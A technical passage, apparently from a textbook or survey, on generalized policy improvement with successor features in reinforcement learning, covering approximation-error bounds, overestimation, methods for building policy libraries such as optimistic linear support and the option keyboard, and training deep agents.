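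Other ways of combining policies lack even the set-max guarantee. Choosing between the coffee policy and the food policy by a coin toss at the start would return 2 on average, less than the food policy alone. Zahavy and colleagues note that mixing the best policy with a worse one always returns less than the best policy alone.

Barreto and colleagues explain that Neville Mehta's earlier agent also chose a policy only once because it maximised the average reward per step, so one number could describe the quality of each policy. Such an agent has no separate value for each state, so it has no reason to reconsider its choice along the way.

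Choosing a policy only once makes the agent's behaviour easier to check beforehand. Someone can watch each stored policy from start to finish and know that the agent will follow one of them. With GPI, they would also have to watch the combined policy, because neither stored policy goes left and then takes b.

### A second round on the same task

The agent could try to improve further by adding the combined policy to the library and applying GPI again with the same weights. By the theorem, the combined policy's action values are at least as high as those of every older policy, in every state and for every action, so they are always the maximum over the enlarged library. The second round is therefore ordinary policy improvement on the combined policy alone.

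In the worked example, this second round recovers the missing 0.3. The combined policy would take z at N, so its value for c at M is 2.3, compared with 2 for b. The improved policy goes left, takes c, then takes z, for a return of 3.3.

Before another round of improvement, however, the agent has to evaluate the combined policy, whose successor features are not in the library. They are not a mixture of the stored ones either, because Q_max is in general not the value of any single policy. In a three-state example, the agent can compute them in a few backups. A large agent with a neural network would have to learn them from experience, so only the first round would keep the method's main benefit of improving without further learning.

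Barreto and colleagues point out that the agent can discard the older policies if the task stays the same. It should keep those policies if the weights might change again. Suppose it keeps the food policy and the first combined policy, discards the coffee policy, and then receives the weights (−1, −1). Both remaining policies would take b at M, so going left appears to be worth −3. The agent therefore goes right and gets a return of −2.5. If it had kept the coffee policy, its return would have been −1.45.

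## What the guarantees say when the estimates are wrong

The proof that a combined policy is no worse than any stored one assumed exact values. A neural network supplies only estimates, and an agent that compares estimates will sometimes take the wrong action. The possible cost depends on the approximation error ε, the largest gap between an estimated action value and the true one over all states, actions and stored policies. In the 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues prove that a combined policy π acting on such estimates satisfies

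Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ) for every state s and action a.

If the estimated action values are off by at most ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate a bad action by ε and underrate a good one by ε, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε. It may also repeat the mistake at every step, and the discounted losses then add up to 2ε/(1 − γ). When ε = 0, the bound reduces to the exact guarantee that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy.

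The proof follows the exact one and keeps track of the errors:

1. For each state and action, the highest estimate, Q̃_max, is within ε of the highest true value, Q_max, because no single estimate is off by more than ε.
2. One Bellman backup of Q̃_max under π gives at least Q_max − γε. The estimates at the next state may be ε too low, and discounting shrinks this to γε.
3. Q_max is at least Q̃_max − ε, so the backup lowers no entry of Q̃_max by more than (1 + γ)ε.
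4. Each further backup lowers the entries by at most γ times as much as the one before. The total drop from Q̃_max to Q^π is therefore at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ).
5. Q̃_max may itself start ε below Q_max. The sum is ε + (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

Ordinary improvement of a single policy carries the same penalty, so for a given ε, combining many policies does not loosen the bound. But ε is a maximum over all stored policies, so adding a policy can raise it but never lower it.

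### The first bound in numbers

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values are at most 100 and the multiplier 2/(1 − γ) is 200. An error of 0.5 therefore allows a loss of 100, the highest possible value, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true of an error of 0.5 at any discount factor, but as the horizon grows, 0.5 becomes a smaller share of the values the network has to estimate.

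| γ | Highest value | Multiplier | Error that empties the bound, as a share of the highest value | Error that limits the loss to 10% of the highest value, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.005% |

The loss can come close to the bound. Suppose a world has one state and two actions, A and B, which give rewards of 1 and 0.81. The only stored policy always takes A, so with γ = 0.99 it is worth 100. Taking B once and then following the stored policy is worth 0.81 + 99 = 99.81. If the network estimates these values as 99.9 and 99.91, each estimate is off by 0.1, about a thousandth of the value. But the agent now takes B at every step and collects 81 instead of 100, a loss of 19 where the bound allows 20. Such small errors can change the agent's choice because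 the values of the two actions differ by only 0.19.

This example depends on errors in the worst direction in a state that the agent never leaves. If the errors were random and changed from state to state, many would not affect the choice, and most of the others would cause a loss of less than 2ε. A loose bound allows for poor performance but does not predict it.

### Distance from the tasks already solved

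The second theorem in the 2016 paper compares the combined policy with the best possible one. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weight vector wⱼ, and the agent now receives weights w, then

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where Q* is the optimal action value for w. The term minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to those of the nearest solved task, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector that any step can produce. Their product limits how much the rewards of the two tasks can differ on a single step. With γ = 0.99, φ_max = 1, a distance of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 200 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 30. At a distance of 0.5 it is at least 100, even with perfect estimates.

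Much of the bound's looseness comes from how it is proved. If rewards change by at most δ per step, the value of any policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). The nearest stored policy can lose that much, and the best policy for the new task can gain that much, so the nearest policy falls short of the best by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The first theorem then adds a term for estimation errors. This argument uses only one stored policy, so the bound does not reflect any benefit from combining several.

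The bound also depends on the scale of the weights, even though scale doesn't affect which policy is best. An agent that has exactly evaluated an optimal policy for weights (1, 1) would also act optimally under (2, 2), but the bound still includes a penalty for the distance of about 1.4 between the two weight vectors. Rescaling the new weights before applying the theorem removes this slack.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the four-room environment, γ is 0.95, so the multiplier is 40, and φ_max is 1. After 250 tasks with random object weights between −1 and 1, a new task is on average about 0.2 from the nearest old one, so the bound allows a loss of about 8 even if ε is zero. The best possible return averages at most 4, because the twelve objects contribute at most 0.25 each on average and the goal contributes 1, so an agent that collected nothing would usually satisfy the bound.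 To guarantee a loss of at most 1 for every task, the library would need a solved task within 0.025 of every possible weight vector, which takes at least 120,000 policies.

Yet Barreto and colleagues report that their agent earned more than twice the average return of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method that also draws on old policies. They also report that probabilistic policy reuse earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Their agent kept learning during each task, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the combined policy. It does show that a method can be useful even when its guarantee is too loose to be informative.

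### Rewards that the features cannot express

Both theorems from 2016 leave out one source of loss: the new reward may lie outside the span of the features. In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues add a term for it. Let r be the true reward, r_w the reward that the agent's weights express, and rⱼ the reward of stored task j. Then

‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r_w‖ + minⱼ ‖r_w − rⱼ‖ + ε),

where ‖·‖ now means the largest absolute difference over all states and actions, and both values refer to the true reward. The first term is the part of the reward that the agent ignores. It counts twice, because the agent misjudges both what the best policy could earn and what its own policy earns. It also grows if the agent infers poor weights from examples of the reward. The last two terms have the same roles as in the 2016 theorem. *Robust Successor Features* derives related bounds for tasks whose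 dynamics differ as well.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D room with four types of object, where the agent sees only first-person images. Normally the agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding a different type. For this test, the researchers replaced those tasks with ones that rewarded the first type, the second, the first and second together, and the third and fourth together. The resulting features can express only rewards that treat the third and fourth types alike. On new tasks that treated them differently, the change hindered transfer in some cases but generally had little effect.

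The paper presents this gentle decline as agreeing with the bound, but on some tasks any result would agree with it. When a task gives a reward of +1 for the third type and −1 for the fourth, the closest reward the features can express is 0 for both, so the first term is 1. With γ = 0.99 the bound is then 200, the largest loss possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem that the method tolerates missing features, at least in that room.

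### Why nobody can simply measure ε

Applying any of these bounds requires knowing ε. Computing it is possible for a small table, but for a deep network it would require finding the largest error across every action, every stored policy and every possible input, including images that never appeared in training.

Testing on a sample gives weaker assurance. If a tester checks a million states from the agent's past experience and finds no error above 0.05, probably fewer than about three in a million such states have a larger error. This holds only for states drawn the same way, and new weights can lead the combined policy to states the old policies rarely reached.

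Even one check takes a lot of sampling, because the tester has to estimate the true value by running the stored policy repeatedly from the chosen state. If discounted returns from that state have a standard deviation of 10, estimating the value of one action under one policy with a standard error of 0.05 takes 40,000 runs.

Researchers usually monitor the training loss, which takes much less computation. In the 2018 experiments, Barreto and colleagues tracked how well newly learned successor features satisfied their Bellman equation, and concluded from the falling loss that the agent could safely add the new policy to its library. A low loss is a sensible requirement, but it is an average over the states in the training data, while ε is a maximum over all states. Small violations of the Bellman equation can also add up over many steps to a much larger value error.

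The error also depends on the weights, because a poor forecast adds no error to the value when its weight is zero. If the forecast of speed is accurate to within 0.01 and the forecast of energy use only to within 0.4, the value is off by at most 0.01 under the weights (1, 0) but may be off by as much as 0.41 under (1, −1).

*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss of agents that learn a policy for every weight vector, so the bound has no term for the distance to a stored task. The loss is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the size of the weight vector times the largest error in the successor features. The multiplier still grows with the horizon, and the error is still a worst case over all states and actions.

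### How taking a maximum selects overestimates

Random errors do not cancel out in generalized policy improvement, because the agent picks the highest estimate. If many policies are equally good, the highest estimate is probably too high. For independent errors from a standard normal distribution, the largest error is expected to be about 0.56 for 2 estimates, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

This would be harmless if it raised every action equally. But errors tend to be larger for actions that the agent has seldom tried. Suppose action A is familiar, with a true value of 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Action B is unfamiliar, with a true value of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. If these true values are the same under every stored policy, the highest estimates average as follows:

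| Stored policies | Highest estimate for A | Highest estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 10.06 | 9.56 |
| 10 | 10.15 | 10.54 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 11.51 |

With one or two policies the agent usually takes A, the better action, but with ten it tends to take B, even though the new policies are as good as the old ones and their estimates are no less accurate. A larger library gives the agent more chances to act on a mistake, although the effect is weaker if the policies share a network, because their errors are then probably correlated.

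Barreto and colleagues recognised in 2016 that an agent may choose an action because its value is overestimated. They therefore kept updating the successor features of whichever policy had the highest estimated value, so that an agent that takes an overrated action sees what follows and lowers its estimate. This works while the agent is learning, although it takes some bad actions in the process. It doesn't help someone who wants to change only the weights of a finished agent.

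### Limiting the estimates

An agent can reject some overestimates without new experience, because the tasks it has already solved limit the possible values on a new one. Kim, Park and Kim, in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, compute a lower and an upper limit for each optimal action value and move any estimate outside them to the nearest limit. The lower limit is the highest value that any stored policy achieves on the new task. For the upper limit, they write the new task's weights as a weighted sum of the old tasks' weights. No policy can do better on an old task than that task's optimal policy, so the same weighted sum of the old optimal values limits the new value. If an old task has a negative weight in the sum, they replace its optimal value with the lowest value that any policy could have on it.

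In the coffee and food example, going left from the start can bring at most 1.5 units of coffee, or at most 2 units of food. Under the weights (1, 1), going left is therefore worth at most 3.5, and the food policy shows it is worth at least 3. The upper and lower limits for going right are both 2.5. If a network correctly estimated the optimal value of going left as 3.3 but estimated going right as 3.6, the agent would go right and get a return of 2.5. Capping the estimate for going right at its upper limit lowers it from 3.6 to 2.5, so the agent goes left.

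The researchers tested this on an 11-by-11 grid with 20 objects, divided into either two or four classes. They used a universal successor features approximator, a single network that outputs successor features for many policies, including policies for tasks it never trained on. Each training task rewarded one class of object. The test tasks gave each class a weight of +1 or −1, so most of them required the agent to avoid something it had only learned to collect. The table shows how often the limits made a difference.

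| Object classes | Highest values raised to the lower limit | Highest values cut to the upper limit | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.94% | 43.01% | 22.11% |
| 4 | 5.60% | 46.86% | 20.78% |

Nearly half of the highest values exceeded the upper limit, and correcting the estimates changed about one action in five. The limits are calculated as if the network's values on its training tasks were exact, so some corrections may have been mistaken. But the corrections improved average scores across eight trained agents, and also in a 3D room where the agent had to reach goals in unfamiliar places.

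These are among the most direct measurements of how wrong the estimates can be, but they apply to a network that extrapolates to new policies. Kim and colleagues note that the constrained method is identical to ordinary GPI if the agent compares only the policies for its training tasks. The method's limits depend on the estimates for those policies, so it cannot correct the errors in a fixed library of badly evaluated policies.

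For that case, the authors suggest measuring uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same problem, but they leave this to future work. Where the networks disagree, the agent could subtract a margin from its estimate or use the lowest one, and so avoid actions that only look good by chance. These pessimistic values would help in the table of actions A and B, where the unfamiliar action has the larger spread. They would not protect against an error that all the networks share, and too large a margin would make the agent reject good actions that it has rarely tried.

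Another remedy is for the agent to plan several steps ahead with a learned model before it consults the library. In *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models*, Alegre and colleagues (2023) report that this consistently outperformed ordinary GPI at various levels of approximation error. The stored values apply only after the planned steps, so discounting shrinks their errors. With γ = 0.99, however, five steps shrink them by only about 5%, and errors in the model also affect the result.

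### Accuracy where the agent actually goes

A guarantee need not depend on the largest value-estimation error across all states. In *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) study max-following, a close relative of GPI in which the agent takes the action chosen by the stored policy with the highest value in the current state. Their method builds the combined policy one step at a time. It first learns the value of every stored policy at the starting states and uses these values to choose the first action. It then runs this partial policy to see which states come next, learns the stored policies' values there, and repeats the process until the end of the episode.

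The resulting guarantee requires only a small average squared error on the states that the combined policy visits. A tester can estimate this error from samples, but not ε. The requirement is still strict, because doubling the episode length makes the error allowed for a given loss 16 times smaller. Doubling the number of policies also halves the allowed error.

The method has to learn values for a particular reward, so it can't respond immediately to new weights. An agent could learn successor features in the same way, but new weights would lead the combined policy to different states, where the accuracy of those features would need to be checked again.

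### Risk is a different problem

Risk-aware methods sound like another answer to unreliable estimates, but they address a different kind of uncertainty. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, penalise policies whose returns vary by chance. Their agent stores the successor features ψ and also a matrix Σ that describes how the feature totals vary and move together. It evaluates each action approximately as

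ψ · w + (β/2) wᵀΣw,

where wᵀΣw is the variance of the return and a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. With β = −0.5, an action with an expected return of 10 and a variance of 4 scores 9, so a certain 9.5 is better.

In one experiment, an agent faced 128 random tasks in a four-room grid with traps that occasionally ended the episode with a penalty. The risk-aware agent collected less reward than the ordinary one, but it triggered fewer and fewer traps as the tasks went on, while the ordinary agent triggered slightly more. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to reach four targets and was tested on eight others. Certain regions brought random penalties, and most of them were centred on test targets. The risk-aware arm often hovered just outside them and incurred considerably fewer penalties than the ordinary one.

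To get this behaviour, the evaluation must account for risk, even if the stored policies are already cautious. In a smaller grid, combining two policies that were each optimal for a risk-averse agent, but evaluating them by expected return alone, produced a policy that was no longer optimal for a risk-averse agent.

The four-room agent used exact tables, so its success doesn't show how the method handles estimation error. A network can be badly wrong about an action whose outcome is certain, and a variance penalty would not reveal the error. The approximate guarantee for the risk-aware method has the same form as before, with a loss of up to 2ε per remaining step, but ε now also includes errors in Σ and in the formula itself. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) instead treats safety as a constraint separate from the reward, and its bound scales with approximation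 error much as the earlier ones do.

### How often the combined policy does worse

The simplest check of the first theorem is to count how often a combined policy earns less than the best policy in its library, but few papers report this count. The main experiments in the 2016 and 2018 papers compare GPI with agents that learn the new task or reuse policies in another way. Kim and colleagues compare versions of GPI with each other. In these comparisons, a method can have a high average score and still fail often on particular tasks.

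The closest result comes from Hussing and colleagues, who tested a simplified version of their method on simulated robot manipulation. The combined policy did at least as well as the stored policies on every task and much better on several. But their method learned the values for each task's own reward, which is easier than evaluating old policies under weights not used in training.

A suitable test for successor features would run each stored policy and the combined policy from the same starting states under many weight vectors. With ten stored policies, 100 weight vectors and 100 episodes for each pairing, this takes 110,000 episodes, which is feasible in many simulators. The weight vectors should include ones with signs and combinations absent from training, because Kim and colleagues found so many impossible estimates there.

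## Which policies the library must contain

The guarantees for combined policies assume a given library. Barreto and colleagues (2018) point out that good features do not ensure a good library. Suppose the four training tasks in their 3D room had each penalised one type of object instead of rewarding it. The tasks would still span the same goals, because reversing the signs of the weights recovers the original tasks, but the best policy for all four would be to stand still.

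Such policies give GPI almost nothing to combine. If the agent stands still after its first action, that action's successor features cover only one step. When the new goal is to collect objects, the combined policy picks up an object it can reach in one step, and otherwise assigns every action a value of zero. By contrast, the agent trained on the original, positive tasks also did well on several test tasks with negative rewards, in some cases considerably better than agents that used Q-learning on the test task itself.

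The paper left open how to define a "behavioural basis", a set of policies that GPI can turn into good policies for a whole family of tasks.

### Covering the space of weights

A simple approach is to solve so many tasks that every new one lies close to a solved one, since the bound on the combined policy's loss tightens as that distance shrinks. However, the number of tasks needed grows exponentially with the number of features, d. In d dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 has 0.1^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the larger ball takes at least 10^d of the smaller ones. That is 100 solved tasks for two features, 10,000 for four and 100 million for eight. Because the scale of the weights does not matter, the designer could cover just the surface of the ball, which removes one dimension, but the growth is still exponential.

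Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, take the bound to imply that, in general, a library can guarantee optimal behaviour only if it has a policy for every weight vector, which would require infinitely many policies. That inference is too strong, because the bound is only an upper limit on the loss and doesn't account for one policy being optimal for many weight vectors. A world with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any given weight vector, so a finite library can cover all the weight vectors.

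### One policy for a range of weights

The earlier GPI example with coffee and food shows how this sharing works. Let u, between 0 and 1, be the weight on coffee and 1 − u the weight on food. Each plan's return is then a straight line in u.

| Plan from the start | (Coffee, food) | Return | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 − 2.5u | u is at most 0.3 |
| Left, b | (1, 2) | 2 − u | never |
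| Left, c, z | (1.4, 1.9) | 1.9 − 0.5u | u is between 0.3 and 0.95 |
| Left, a | (1.5, 0) | 1.5u | u is at least 0.95 |

Imagine a diagram with u on the horizontal axis and the return on the vertical axis. The highest line at each point traces a path of three segments, which falls steeply, then falls gently, then rises, with bends at 0.3 and 0.95. The three plans on this path form the convex coverage set, the smallest set that contains an optimal policy for every weight vector in the family. (The two remaining plans, which end in x or y, never rise above the path.)

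The set doesn't include the plan of going left and taking b, even though no other plan beats it on both features. It brings more food than the plan that ends in z and more coffee than going right. But its line never reaches the top, so a person who steers the agent by setting its weights can never make this plan optimal.

The coverage set comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that balance several rewards. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, show that a family of tasks with d reward features is equivalent to a problem with d objectives. They prove that GPI with a complete coverage set is optimal for every weight vector in the family, because the set contains an optimal policy for each vector and GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy. Like the original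 GPI theorem, this result requires exact values.

A complete coverage set is sufficient, but GPI may need fewer policies. Suppose the library in the example holds only the policy that is optimal for equal weights, which goes left, takes c and then takes z. When only food counts, GPI goes right, because it estimates a return of 2.5 for going right and 1.9 for going left. When only coffee counts, it goes left and takes a, which would bring 0.5, while c would bring 0.4. With this one policy, GPI gets the best return for every u from 0 to 1. With the earlier library, which held one policy for coffee and one for food, its return was 0.3 below the best under the weights (1, 1).

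These results depend on which weights are allowed. Alegre and colleagues consider only weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. They say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward does not change its optimal policies, but rescaling cannot remove a minus sign. Under the weights (−1, −1), an agent using the single-policy library goes right and gets a return of −2.5, although −1.45 is possible. If the designer knows that something is always undesirable, they can put the minus sign in its feature. If people might want either more or less of something, the designer can include both its feature and the negative of that feature, which takes two features instead of one.

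### Optimistic linear support

To build a coverage set, Alegre and colleagues adapted an existing multi-objective algorithm called optimistic linear support:

1. Learn the best policy for each feature alone.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes. In the diagram these are the bends in the path.
3. At each corner, compute the most that any policy could earn without beating an optimal policy on a task already solved. Subtract the return of the best stored policy to get the largest possible improvement.
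4. Learn a policy for the corner with the largest possible improvement, and keep it if its successor features are new.
5. Return to step 2 until no untested corner remains.

In the example, the algorithm first finds the coffee plan (1.5, 0) and the food plan (0, 2.5). Their lines cross at u = 0.625, where each returns about 0.94. No policy could earn more than 1.875 there, because no plan collects more than 1.5 units of coffee or 2.5 of food. Training at u = 0.625 yields the plan that ends in z, which earns about 1.59. The new corners are at 0.3 and 0.95, and training there finds nothing better, so the agent has solved five tasks and kept three policies.

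The algorithm needs to check only the corner weights. Between two neighbouring corners, the return of the best stored policy is a straight line. The optimal return is the maximum of many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two is therefore largest at one of the corners, so if no new policy can improve the return at any corner, none can improve it at any other weight vector.

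The same reasoning gives a guarantee for an incomplete library. If the largest possible improvement at every corner is below 0.1, the best stored policy is within 0.1 of optimal for every weight vector in the family, and so is GPI. This guarantee uses returns that the agent has already measured, unlike the bound based on distance. It assumes that training finds an optimal policy for each task, and it weakens accordingly if the policies are only nearly optimal.

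Alegre and colleagues first tested the method on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine searches for treasure on a 10-by-11 grid. One feature is the value of the treasure, and the other is −1 at every step, so a positive weight on it penalises delay. The coverage set has ten members, one for each treasure. GPI reproduced all ten with only three stored policies. Without GPI, the stored policies did not cover all ten until the 13th round of training. The algorithm would not have stopped after three rounds, because its stopping rule evaluates each stored policy separately and does not account for the policies GPI can derive from them.

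A second test used a simulated two-joint arm with four features, one for its distance to each of four targets. Neural networks estimated the successor features. The method solved the problem with five policies, while competing methods came close but did not match it even with three times as many policies. GPI clearly outperformed the best single stored policy up to the fifth round, when the library was still incomplete.

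### One policy for each feature

Alver and Precup prove that having only as many policies as features can be enough, under stricter conditions. Actions must have deterministic outcomes, each feature must be either 0 or a fixed positive number, and the agent must be able to trigger any one feature without triggering the others. A grid with several types of item can satisfy these conditions, but a robot whose features are speed and energy use does not, because it cannot move without using energy.

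The construction trains one policy per feature, using a reward with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. Each policy learns to collect one type of item and avoid the rest, so its successor features have a single non-zero entry. Its value under a new goal therefore has the same sign as the goal's weight on that item. GPI can use the policy when the weight is positive and ignore it when the weight is negative, without losing the ability to collect other items.

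GPI with this library collects the highest possible total reward for every weight vector. The total is undiscounted, so the agent may take much longer than necessary to collect it.

Alver and Precup tested a library of two policies on a 10-by-10 grid with two types of item. The combined policy did well on all 17 tasks, which covered every combination of signs for the reward weights except two negatives. Adding up to three more policies brought no further benefit. They also tested the default library from earlier studies, in which each policy collects one type of item and ignores the other. It failed when one type was good and the other bad, because an agent walks through items it ignores, so neither policy had learned to avoid anything.

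The result did not carry over to discounted returns. The same construction performed poorly when Alegre and colleagues ran it on a 13-by-13 grid with three types of object and a discount factor of 0.95. They believe discounting was responsible, since the original guarantee does not cover it.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Zahavy and colleagues choose policies by their performance on the least favourable goal. The possible goals are all weight vectors of length at most 1, including those with negative weights. The algorithm starts with the best policy for a random weight vector. It then finds the weights under which the best policy in the library earns the least, a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. It learns the best policy for those weights, adds it to the library and repeats the search. Each new policy strictly raises the worst-case return, and the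 algorithm stops when no single addition could raise it further.

The method can also remove policies, because only those that tie for the highest return under the worst weights are needed to preserve the worst-case guarantee. Removing the others is risky if the weights are expected to change, since a policy that is useless under the worst weights may be the best one under different weights.

On their 10-by-10 grid, the researchers measured the average return over 500 random weight vectors. Their method reached an average return of 0.1 with four policies. The baseline that trained on one feature at a time needed seven, and the one that trained on random weights needed nine. This was somewhat surprising, since the algorithm optimises the worst case and not the average.

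The researchers also applied the method to six simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, using 3 to 24 features for positions and velocities. Each policy trained for two million steps. The worst-case return rose as the library grew, and the policies were varied, including different ways of moving and several poses that resembled yoga. However, the experiment did not use the suite's own rewards, so it does not show that the policies would serve the goals people usually set for these bodies.

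The algorithm can stop even when better policies exist for some goals, a weakness that follows from one of the paper's results. Suppose exactly one of d features equals 1 at each step and the others equal 0. After normalisation, the successor features are the shares of discounted time that the agent spends on each feature, so they add up to 1. If every weight is −1/√d, every policy earns exactly −1/√d, or about −0.45 for five features. No library can have a better worst case than this, and the algorithm stops once a library reaches that limit.

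Something similar happened when Alegre and colleagues ran the method on Deep Sea Treasure. The method learned no new policies after solving the task with the lowest optimal return, although the library was still suboptimal for other weights. Optimistic linear support avoids this problem because it prioritizes the goals with the largest possible improvement. A goal on which every policy does badly offers little improvement, so it gets low priority.

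### The option keyboard

The library can also be smaller if the agent learns how to use it. In the option keyboard, for example, a learned controller varies the weights given to GPI. The name comes from Richard Sutton's analogy, in which basic skills are piano keys and combinations of them are chords. Barreto and colleagues compare ordinary GPI to playing one endless chord, because its weights never change.

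The controller is itself a reinforcement learning agent, whose actions are weight vectors. After the controller picks a vector, GPI selects movements until it selects a special termination action, and then the controller picks again. The stored policies must include forecasts for the termination action. With d basic skills, each defined by its own reward, the agent needs d² value functions, because it evaluates each skill under every reward.

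In one of the paper's experiments, an agent must keep its nutrients within set ranges by collecting food. Nutrient levels fall at every step, so a food that was harmful a moment ago can become useful. At any time the agent may want a nutrient, want to avoid it or not care, so there are 3^m combinations for m nutrients. With two nutrients, the researchers trained two policies and let the controller choose among the eight combinations that express some preference. These combinations were useful even when the two policies alone were of little use.

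In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors had to reach a target that kept moving to new places. Its three stored policies walked in directions 120 degrees apart. A controller that could choose among more directions learned more slowly but performed better in the end. Even counting the time spent on the stored policies, learning with them was faster than learning to control the motors directly.

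The keyboard needs a suitable set of keys, in addition to extra training for each goal. In early work, researchers chose the keys by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) derives them automatically from the agent's successor representation, which gives skills based on mutually orthogonal vectors. This removes the manual work but does not guarantee that the keyboard can produce the best policy for every weight vector.

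### An optimal basis for the keyboard

In 2025, Alegre and colleagues introduced a method with such a guarantee, the Option Keyboard Basis. Its controller receives the task's weights as well as the current state, and it can choose new weights for GPI at every step. Because the controller trains on many tasks in advance, it can respond to a new weight vector without further learning. The method builds the library as follows:

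1. Learn one policy, for example the best one for equal weights.
2. Train the controller on the corner weights of the policies that the keyboard can currently produce.
3. At each corner, check whether any action would earn more than the one the keyboard selects. If the controller is fully trained, such an action shows that the library cannot express the optimal policy.
4. Learn a policy for one of the tasks that fail this check, remove redundant policies and return to step 2. Stop when no task fails.

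The final library is no larger than the convex coverage set, and the keyboard is optimal for every non-negative weight vector. The proof assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its task and that the controller finds the optimal behaviour whenever the library allows it. In the experiments, the researchers check only a sample of past experience and train the controller for at most five rounds, so they test an approximation of the method.

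How many policies can be left out depends on the environment. If each goal requires the agent to go down a separate corridor, policies for other goals do not help, so the library has to be as large as the coverage set. In Minecart, where a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, two or three policies were enough for nearly optimal returns across the test tasks. The method also outperformed optimistic linear support with GPI in a driving simulation whose three features were speed, use of the right-hand lane and avoidance of lane changes.

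Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment in each round, but the controller used half of the training data, so the keyboard's stored policies had only half as much experience. The researchers report that total computation time was still similar to or lower than that of the competing methods, because the agent had fewer policies to learn and evaluate.

A trained controller can also compensate for errors in the library. It learns from the results of the weights it chooses, so it can avoid weights that lead GPI to a bad action, even when the stored forecasts overestimate that action's value. Alegre and colleagues conclude that the keyboard is much more robust to approximation errors than GPI. This is plausible for a well-trained controller, but a poorly trained one can do worse than passing the true weights to GPI.

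To test the methods with more features, the researchers used a simulated robot arm that moves a block, with one feature for the block's distance to each of two, four, six or eight targets. As the number of targets increased, the keyboard's advantage over optimistic linear support grew, but its advantage over a version that chose its training tasks at random shrank. The exact choice of stored policies seems to matter less with more features, because the controller has more ways to adjust the agent's behaviour.

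The table compares how several of the quantities in this section grow.

| Features | Tasks needed to cover the unit ball to within 0.1 | Combinations of wanting, avoiding and ignoring | Combinations of wanting and avoiding | Policies with one per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 100 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | at least 10,000 | 81 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | at least 100 million | 6,561 | 256 | 8 |

GPI can need far fewer policies than a coverage set contains. Suppose an agent can collect any combination of eight types of item, and people may want or not want each type. Each of the 256 combinations of wanted types has a different best policy, so a coverage set needs at least 256 policies. Under Alver and Precup's conditions, GPI can obtain the highest total reward with eight.

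Outside those special conditions, nobody has shown that the library can stay small as features are added. Alegre and colleagues note that coverage sets often grow exponentially with the number of features. The keyboard's library may be much smaller than a coverage set, but the theorem guarantees only that it is no larger. The number of corner weights also grows exponentially in general, and both optimistic linear support and the keyboard method have to compute them, even if they store fewer policies.

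If each state has its own feature, a coverage set contains an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on the state. Alegre and colleagues (2022) show that optimistic linear support can in principle find this set, which solves an open problem in how agents discover skills without rewards. They add that this may be challenging in practice because there would be as many features as states.

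## Training deep agents with a library of policies

An agent that receives only camera images usually has to learn its features, policies and successor features from the same experience, and each depends on the others. The successor features become out of date whenever the features change, the policies use the successor features to choose actions, and the agent fits the features to data that the policies collect. In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues compare this to learning from a reward that keeps changing. They found that learning features and successor features together could be unstable in practice.

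An agent can get around this problem in two ways. It can first learn the features while using ordinary action values, and store successor features only for later tasks, as one version of the 2016 agent did. GPI then cannot use the policies from the first tasks, because they have no successor features. Alternatively, the agent can save all its experience and compute the successor features once the features are final. This takes a lot of storage for an agent that trains on hundreds of millions of images, and any errors in the features carry over into the successor features.

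### Using rewards as features

The 2018 paper solves this by using the rewards of the training tasks, or "base tasks", as the features. The agent observes these rewards directly, so the features no longer change as it learns.

If the base tasks are varied enough, their rewards can serve as features and still express every task that the underlying features can. Suppose the underlying features are coffee, c, and food, f, and the two base tasks have rewards r₁ = c + f and r₂ = c − f. A new task with reward 3c + f can be written as 2r₁ + r₂. The agent can therefore use r₁ and r₂ as its features, with weights (2, 1), and never has to work out c and f separately.

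The general argument stacks the weight vectors of the base tasks into a matrix W, so that the list of base rewards is r = Wφ. If W contains at least d linearly independent weight vectors, where d is the number of features, then

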